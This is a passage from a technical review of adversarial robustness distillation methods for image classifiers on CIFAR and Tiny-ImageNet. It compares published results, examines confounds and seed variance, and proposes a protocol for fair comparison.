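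The first question is whether the teacher was the same. A footnote in the 2026 paper identifies it as Chen2021LTD_WRN34_20, but refers to a list in which the only Chen2021 model is the WRN-34-10. The reference to the list is probably a slip, because Lee and Chung give this teacher an entropy of 1.882 on the hard images and elsewhere give the WRN-34-10 an entropy of 1.906. If the teacher was the WRN-34-10 after all, the 2025 lead to compare with is 1.39 points, which is still far more than 0.24.

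| Paper | Weight decay | ARD, PGD-20 | RSLAD, PGD-20 | ARD, AutoAttack | RSLAD, AutoAttack | RSLAD's lead, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5e-4 | 52.13% | 54.68% | 48.78% | 50.58% | 1.80 |
| 2026 | 2e-4 | 54.14% | 54.30% | 49.62% | 49.86% | 0.24 |

ARD gained 0.84 points and RSLAD lost 0.72, so the difference between their scores changed by 1.56 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the pooled figure from the 2025 paper, the change has a standard error of 0.5 points and is about three standard errors in size. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, it would be about two standard errors.

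The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the discrepancy either. At their best epochs in the 2026 paper, the two methods are 0.07 points apart under PGD-20, compared with 2.55 in the 2025 paper.

Weight decay is the obvious remaining explanation, but the methods themselves may also have changed. Lee and Chung kept each method's original settings for the 2026 experiments, including a temperature of 30 for ARD on CIFAR-10. Their 2025 summaries omit ARD's temperature and RSLAD's term on clean images. Training both methods at both weight decays, with everything else fixed, would take four runs per seed and show whether weight decay explains the difference.

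Other groups' results are mostly closer to the larger lead. RSLAD beats ARD by 1.5 and 2.4 points in the CARD paper and by 1.2 in Takahashi and colleagues' table. Zi and colleagues found a lead of 1.8 points when they trained both for 300 epochs. RSLAD is probably better than ARD with a suitable teacher, but how much better depends on the recipe.

### Rankings that reverse

Among the 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's large comparison, AdaAD beat RSLAD every time with a ResNet-18 student. Li and colleagues found the opposite with MobileNetV2:

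| Dataset | Teacher | Paper | RSLAD, AutoAttack | AdaAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ST, WRN-28-10 | CARD | 50.49% | 49.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ST, WRN-34-10 | CARD | 50.28% | 49.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ST, WRN-34-10 | CARD | 26.94% | 25.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson2024, WRN-94-16 | SAAD | 42.56% | 43.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal2021, WRN-28-10 | SAAD | 41.78% | 41.95% |

The student's architecture can't be the whole reason, since AdaAD leads with the same MobileNetV2 in the last two rows. Training length may be part of it. Li and colleagues followed each method's published protocol where they could, and those protocols specify 300 epochs for RSLAD and 200 for AdaAD. Lee and Chung trained both for 200. The teachers also differ, and some of the leads are too small to trust.

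An overconfident teacher can also change how the methods rank. In the 2026 paper, RSLAD ranks third of five under AutoAttack when the teacher is the Chen2021 WRN-34-20. With the Gowal2021 WRN-70-16, it ranks last at 38.40%, 1.7 points behind ARD. A paper that uses a single teacher therefore supports a claim only about that teacher, and it would need to test several more to support a general ranking.

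### CARD's second round of training

The CARD paper claims that a finished student can improve its own teacher, and that the improved teacher can then improve the student. After the frozen student has refined the teacher for 20 epochs, the student itself continues for 30 more. During the refinement, the teacher minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,T(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_{\text{inv}})\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

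The first term is RSLAD's attack and loss with the two networks' roles swapped. An attack finds the image $x_{\text{adv}}$ on which the teacher's output is furthest from the student's output on the clean image, and the teacher learns to close the gap. The second term uses an image $x_{\text{inv}}$, perturbed within the budget to lower the student's loss on the correct label. The student's output on $x_{\text{inv}}$ is therefore a better target for the teacher than the student's output on the clean image. The weight λ balances the two terms.

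A weaker student could easily pass its mistakes on to the teacher. Li and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps a correct answer if the student is right by a margin $m$ and the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the teacher's is below $m^2/2$. Suppose the correct answer is "cat" and the student gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and truck 0.1. The margin is 0.5, so the divergence must stay below 0.125. A teacher with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.097 and still answers "cat". The theorem shows when feedback is safe, but not that it helps. Li and colleagues say their further bound on the teacher's error doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

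These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 after one cycle:

| Student | Teacher | AdaAD | AdaAD, then CARD | AdaAD with IGDM | AdaAD with IGDM, then CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | 51.90% | 52.26% | 52.75% | 52.92% |
| ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | 52.02% | 52.22% | 52.65% | 53.10% |
| MobileNetV2 | WRN-28-10 | 49.57% | 50.36% | 50.20% | 50.69% |
| MobileNetV2 | WRN-34-10 | 49.95% | 50.02% | 50.34% | 50.37% |

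With ResNet-18, CARD adds 0.17 and 0.45 points to AdaAD with IGDM. The gains in all eight comparisons are positive and average 0.32 points. That consistency is some evidence that the gains aren't just luck, although the comparisons share test images and teachers. Li and colleagues don't report repeated seeds or say how they chose the checkpoint.

The bigger problem is that the CARD student trains for 30 more epochs than its baseline. Li and colleagues ran an equal-length control with the unrefined teacher only for AdaAD on CIFAR-100, where refinement added about a quarter of a point. No such control exists for CIFAR-10 or for AdaAD with IGDM, so the gains of 0.17 and 0.45 points could come entirely from longer training.

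The ResNet-18 control deserves a closer look because Li and colleagues also varied the targets for refining the teacher:

| Teacher refinement on CIFAR-100 | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None, extra student epochs only | 58.48% | 27.92% |
| Student's clean output in both terms | 58.76% | 27.96% |
| Student's helped output in both terms | 60.98% | 27.73% |
| CARD's combination | 59.66% | 28.19% |
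| Correct labels only | 61.85% | 23.64% |

Two plausible versions of student feedback do no better than leaving the teacher unchanged, with differences of +0.04 and −0.19 points. The full method leads by 0.27 points, but a lead that small is less convincing when the method is the best of several variants compared on the same test set. CARD's 1.2-point gain in clean accuracy over the control is the stronger result. The last row is also consistent with the case against overconfident teachers, since training on labels should make the teacher more confident.

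A second cycle of the feedback loop barely changes AutoAttack accuracy with AdaAD and a ResNet-18. The differences are −0.04 and +0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on CIFAR-100.

### SAAD's weighting and weight averaging

SAAD's main results combine entropy weights with weight averaging, which the baselines lack. Lee and Chung's separate experiment with averaged baselines covers only a ResNet-18 with the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 as teacher. It gives three of the four AutoAttack scores needed to separate the two changes:

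| | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.76% | 48.18% |
| SAAD | Not reported | 50.35% |

SAAD leads by 2.2 points when both methods use averaging. The weights might add more without averaging, because weighting and averaging both reduce robust overfitting and their benefits probably overlap. The missing score is needed to determine how much each contributes on its own.

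The 2.2 points also include SAAD's approximate attack and its altered form of the IGDM term. Fortunately, Lee and Chung applied the entropy weights to simpler methods too. These are accuracies under the C&W attack with the same teacher:

| Method | Original | With weight averaging | With entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 42.22% | 47.68% | 50.39% |
| RSLAD | 42.22% | 48.16% | 50.46% |
| AdaAD | 44.90% | 48.05% | 51.99% |

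Scores rise by 2.3 to 3.9 points from the third column to the last. The weights look useful whether or not the runs in the last column used averaging. If those runs did, the rise comes from adding the weights, and if they didn't, the weights alone beat averaging alone by that much. This comparison supports SAAD better than its headline comparison does.

The weights lower clean accuracy. ARD reaches 85.33% with averaging and 81.95% with entropy weights. The full method avoids this loss in its SAAD-C variant, which adds a clean-image term. SAAD-C scores 86.39% on clean images and 49.72% under AutoAttack, against 86.09% and 48.18% for IGDM with averaging.

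SAAD leads IGDM by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging alone could produce both leads if it helps as much on those datasets as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the smallest gain from averaging was 2.9 points.

### Information-bottleneck distillation with two teachers

Takahashi and colleagues start from Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), which Kuang, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, introduced. An information bottleneck keeps what an input reveals about the answer and discards the rest. Computing that exactly is hard, so IBD approximates it with a loss in three parts:

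$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), T\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'), T\big) + \beta\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big(t_i(x') - s_j(x')\big)^2$$

The first two parts train the student on the robust teacher's soft labels $T$ for the clean and attacked images. The third part matches the student's inner features $s_j$ to the teacher's $t_i$, after a transformation makes them the same size. Learned attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine which layers to match. Takahashi and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.8.

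Double Distillation and Joint Distillation both add an ordinary teacher to raise clean accuracy. In Double Distillation, this teacher supplies the soft labels for clean images. In Joint Distillation, the student also matches the teacher's inner features. The paper concludes that both methods balance clean and robust accuracy better than IBD does, measured by the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$ of the two accuracies.

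That conclusion rests on their rerun of IBD. They don't list Kuang and colleagues' original scores beside it, so their tables can't show whether the rerun is as strong as the original. A reader should make that comparison before crediting the second teacher with any gain. The tables do show how much the rerun changes with its settings. The "global" setup applies weight decay to every parameter and uses 10 attack steps in training, while the "selective" setup exempts some parameters and uses 20 steps.

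| Method | Setup | α | Clean | AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | Global | 0.90 | 83.25% | 51.81% | 63.87 |
| IBD without attention | Global | 0.90 | 83.25% | 51.93% | 63.96 |
| IBD | Selective | 0.90 | 83.62% | 51.78% | 63.96 |
| IBD | Selective | 0.85 | 83.65% | 52.07% | 64.19 |
| Double Distillation | Global | 0.90 | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.02 |
| Joint Distillation | Global | 0.90 | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.16 |

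At an α of 0.90, with each method in its better setup, Joint Distillation beats IBD by 0.20 on the harmonic mean. But at an α of 0.85, IBD scores 64.19, slightly higher than every two-teacher result. Takahashi and colleagues report this run in an appendix but use the 0.90 run in their main comparison. Joint Distillation still leads under PGD and C&W, so the claim holds on the weaker tests but not on the strictest.

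These differences are too small to matter without repeated seeds, and the paper reports none. In the global setup, removing the attention weights, which are supposed to choose the layers, even raised IBD's robust accuracy slightly. The weights in that setup become equal after about a dozen epochs.

The gain in clean accuracy looks real. Both two-teacher methods beat IBD on clean images by 0.3 to 0.7 points at every α tested, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell in every case but one. On CIFAR-100, Joint Distillation adds 1.2 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.25 under AutoAttack, so its harmonic mean is only 0.03 higher. Training takes about one and a half times as long.

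The choice of summary measure also affects the rankings. Near these scores, one point of robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean about as much as 2.6 points of clean accuracy, because the ratio of their effects is $(a/b)^2$, where $a$ is clean accuracy and $b$ is robust accuracy. An ordinary average weights them equally. In Takahashi and colleagues' comparison, B-MTARD has 89.52% clean and 45.12% AutoAttack accuracy, which puts it slightly ahead of ARD on the ordinary average (67.3 to 67.2) and well behind on the harmonic mean (60.0 to 62.9). Reporting both accuracies avoids having to choose a summary measure and lets readers catch slips. For example, the harmonic mean of 62.91 printed for RSLAD repeats ARD's, while RSLAD's own accuracies give 63.67.

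### A protocol for a fair comparison

A new method deserves credit for a gain if the gain survives when everything else is equal. The following procedure comes close to that for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

1. Choose two public teachers, one with high entropy on the hard images and one with low. The Chen2021 WRN-34-10 and the Gowal2021 WRN-28-10 are suitable.
2. Train adversarial training, TRADES, the method the new one builds on and the strongest competitor in the same code.
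3. Give each method the same number of epochs, or add a baseline with the extra epochs. Count any epochs spent on the teacher separately.
4. Let each method try the same number of settings, and choose among them on held-out training images.
5. Use weight averaging for every method or for none.
6. Train at least three seeds per method after the settings are fixed.
7. Report AutoAttack and clean accuracy at the last checkpoint and at the best one on the held-out images.
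8. Compare students on the same test images, and publish the result for each image.
9. Remove each new component in turn, and also test it alone on the base method.

Comparing two trained students on the same test images shows only whether one student beats the other, so showing that one training method beats another requires training with several seeds.

Suppose two methods each have three runs, and the runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between the averages has a standard error of

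$$0.4\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13} = 0.33$$

If the deviation were known in advance, a difference of 1.96 × 0.33 = 0.64 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. With only six runs the deviation itself is uncertain, so the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom applies and the multiplier rises to 2.78. The threshold becomes 0.9 points. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other cases:

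| Seeds per method | Deviation of 0.25 points | Deviation of 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The test would still miss a true gain equal to the threshold about half the time. By this standard, three seeds are enough to confirm SAAD's 2.2-point lead over IGDM with averaging. They are too few to confirm CARD's gains on ResNet-18 or the differences between IBD and its two-teacher versions, even at the smaller deviation.

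CARD could use a more sensitive design because its student continues from the baseline student. Each seed then yields a matched pair, and differences between the starting students cancel. The other student in each pair should be the baseline student after 30 extra epochs with the unrefined teacher. Suppose three pairs show gains of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 points. The mean gain is 0.32 with a standard error of 0.07, and their ratio, 4.36, just exceeds the 4.30 needed for significance with three pairs. Pairing helps little when two methods share only a seed number, because their training paths soon diverge.

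For the three claims above, a few runs would be more informative than another full table of results:

| Claim | Runs that would test it |
|---|---|
| CARD's teacher refinement improves AdaAD with IGDM on CIFAR-10 | The same students with 30 extra epochs and the unrefined teacher |
| SAAD's entropy weights cause its lead | SAAD without weight averaging, and IGDM with it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet |
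| A second teacher improves IBD's balance | IBD and Joint Distillation with the same search over α and both setups, on several seeds |

Computing time is an obstacle. At the speeds Lee and Chung measured on one A6000 card, training three seeds with two teachers takes about 68 hours for ARD, 248 for SAAD and over 1,000 for AdaAD with IGDM. A group with less computing power can restrict the slower methods to one student and dataset, and make a narrower claim.

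### The case for each method's own settings

Some researchers will reasonably object to equal settings, because a loss and its training schedule are developed together and a shared recipe can suit one method better than another. In Zi and colleagues' runs, longer training lowered the best score of plain adversarial training but slightly raised that of TRADES. RSLAD's changing lead over ARD also shows that the choice of shared recipe affects the comparison. Users will normally run a method with its published settings, so those settings give the score they can expect.

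A method's published score reflects its loss, schedule, averaging and tuning together, so it can't show that the loss caused the gain. Published settings also reflect unequal tuning effort. Researchers have usually tuned the newest method on the same benchmark, while competing methods keep settings chosen years earlier for other teachers.

Equal tuning answers most of the objection without requiring every method to use the same settings. Each method can start from its published recipe and try, for instance, the six combinations of two weight decays (2e-4 and 5e-4) and three training lengths (100, 200 and 300 epochs). If the new method wins both with the published recipes and after equal tuning, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain its lead. If it wins only with the published recipes, its recipe is better, and the next experiment should train the old loss with that recipe.
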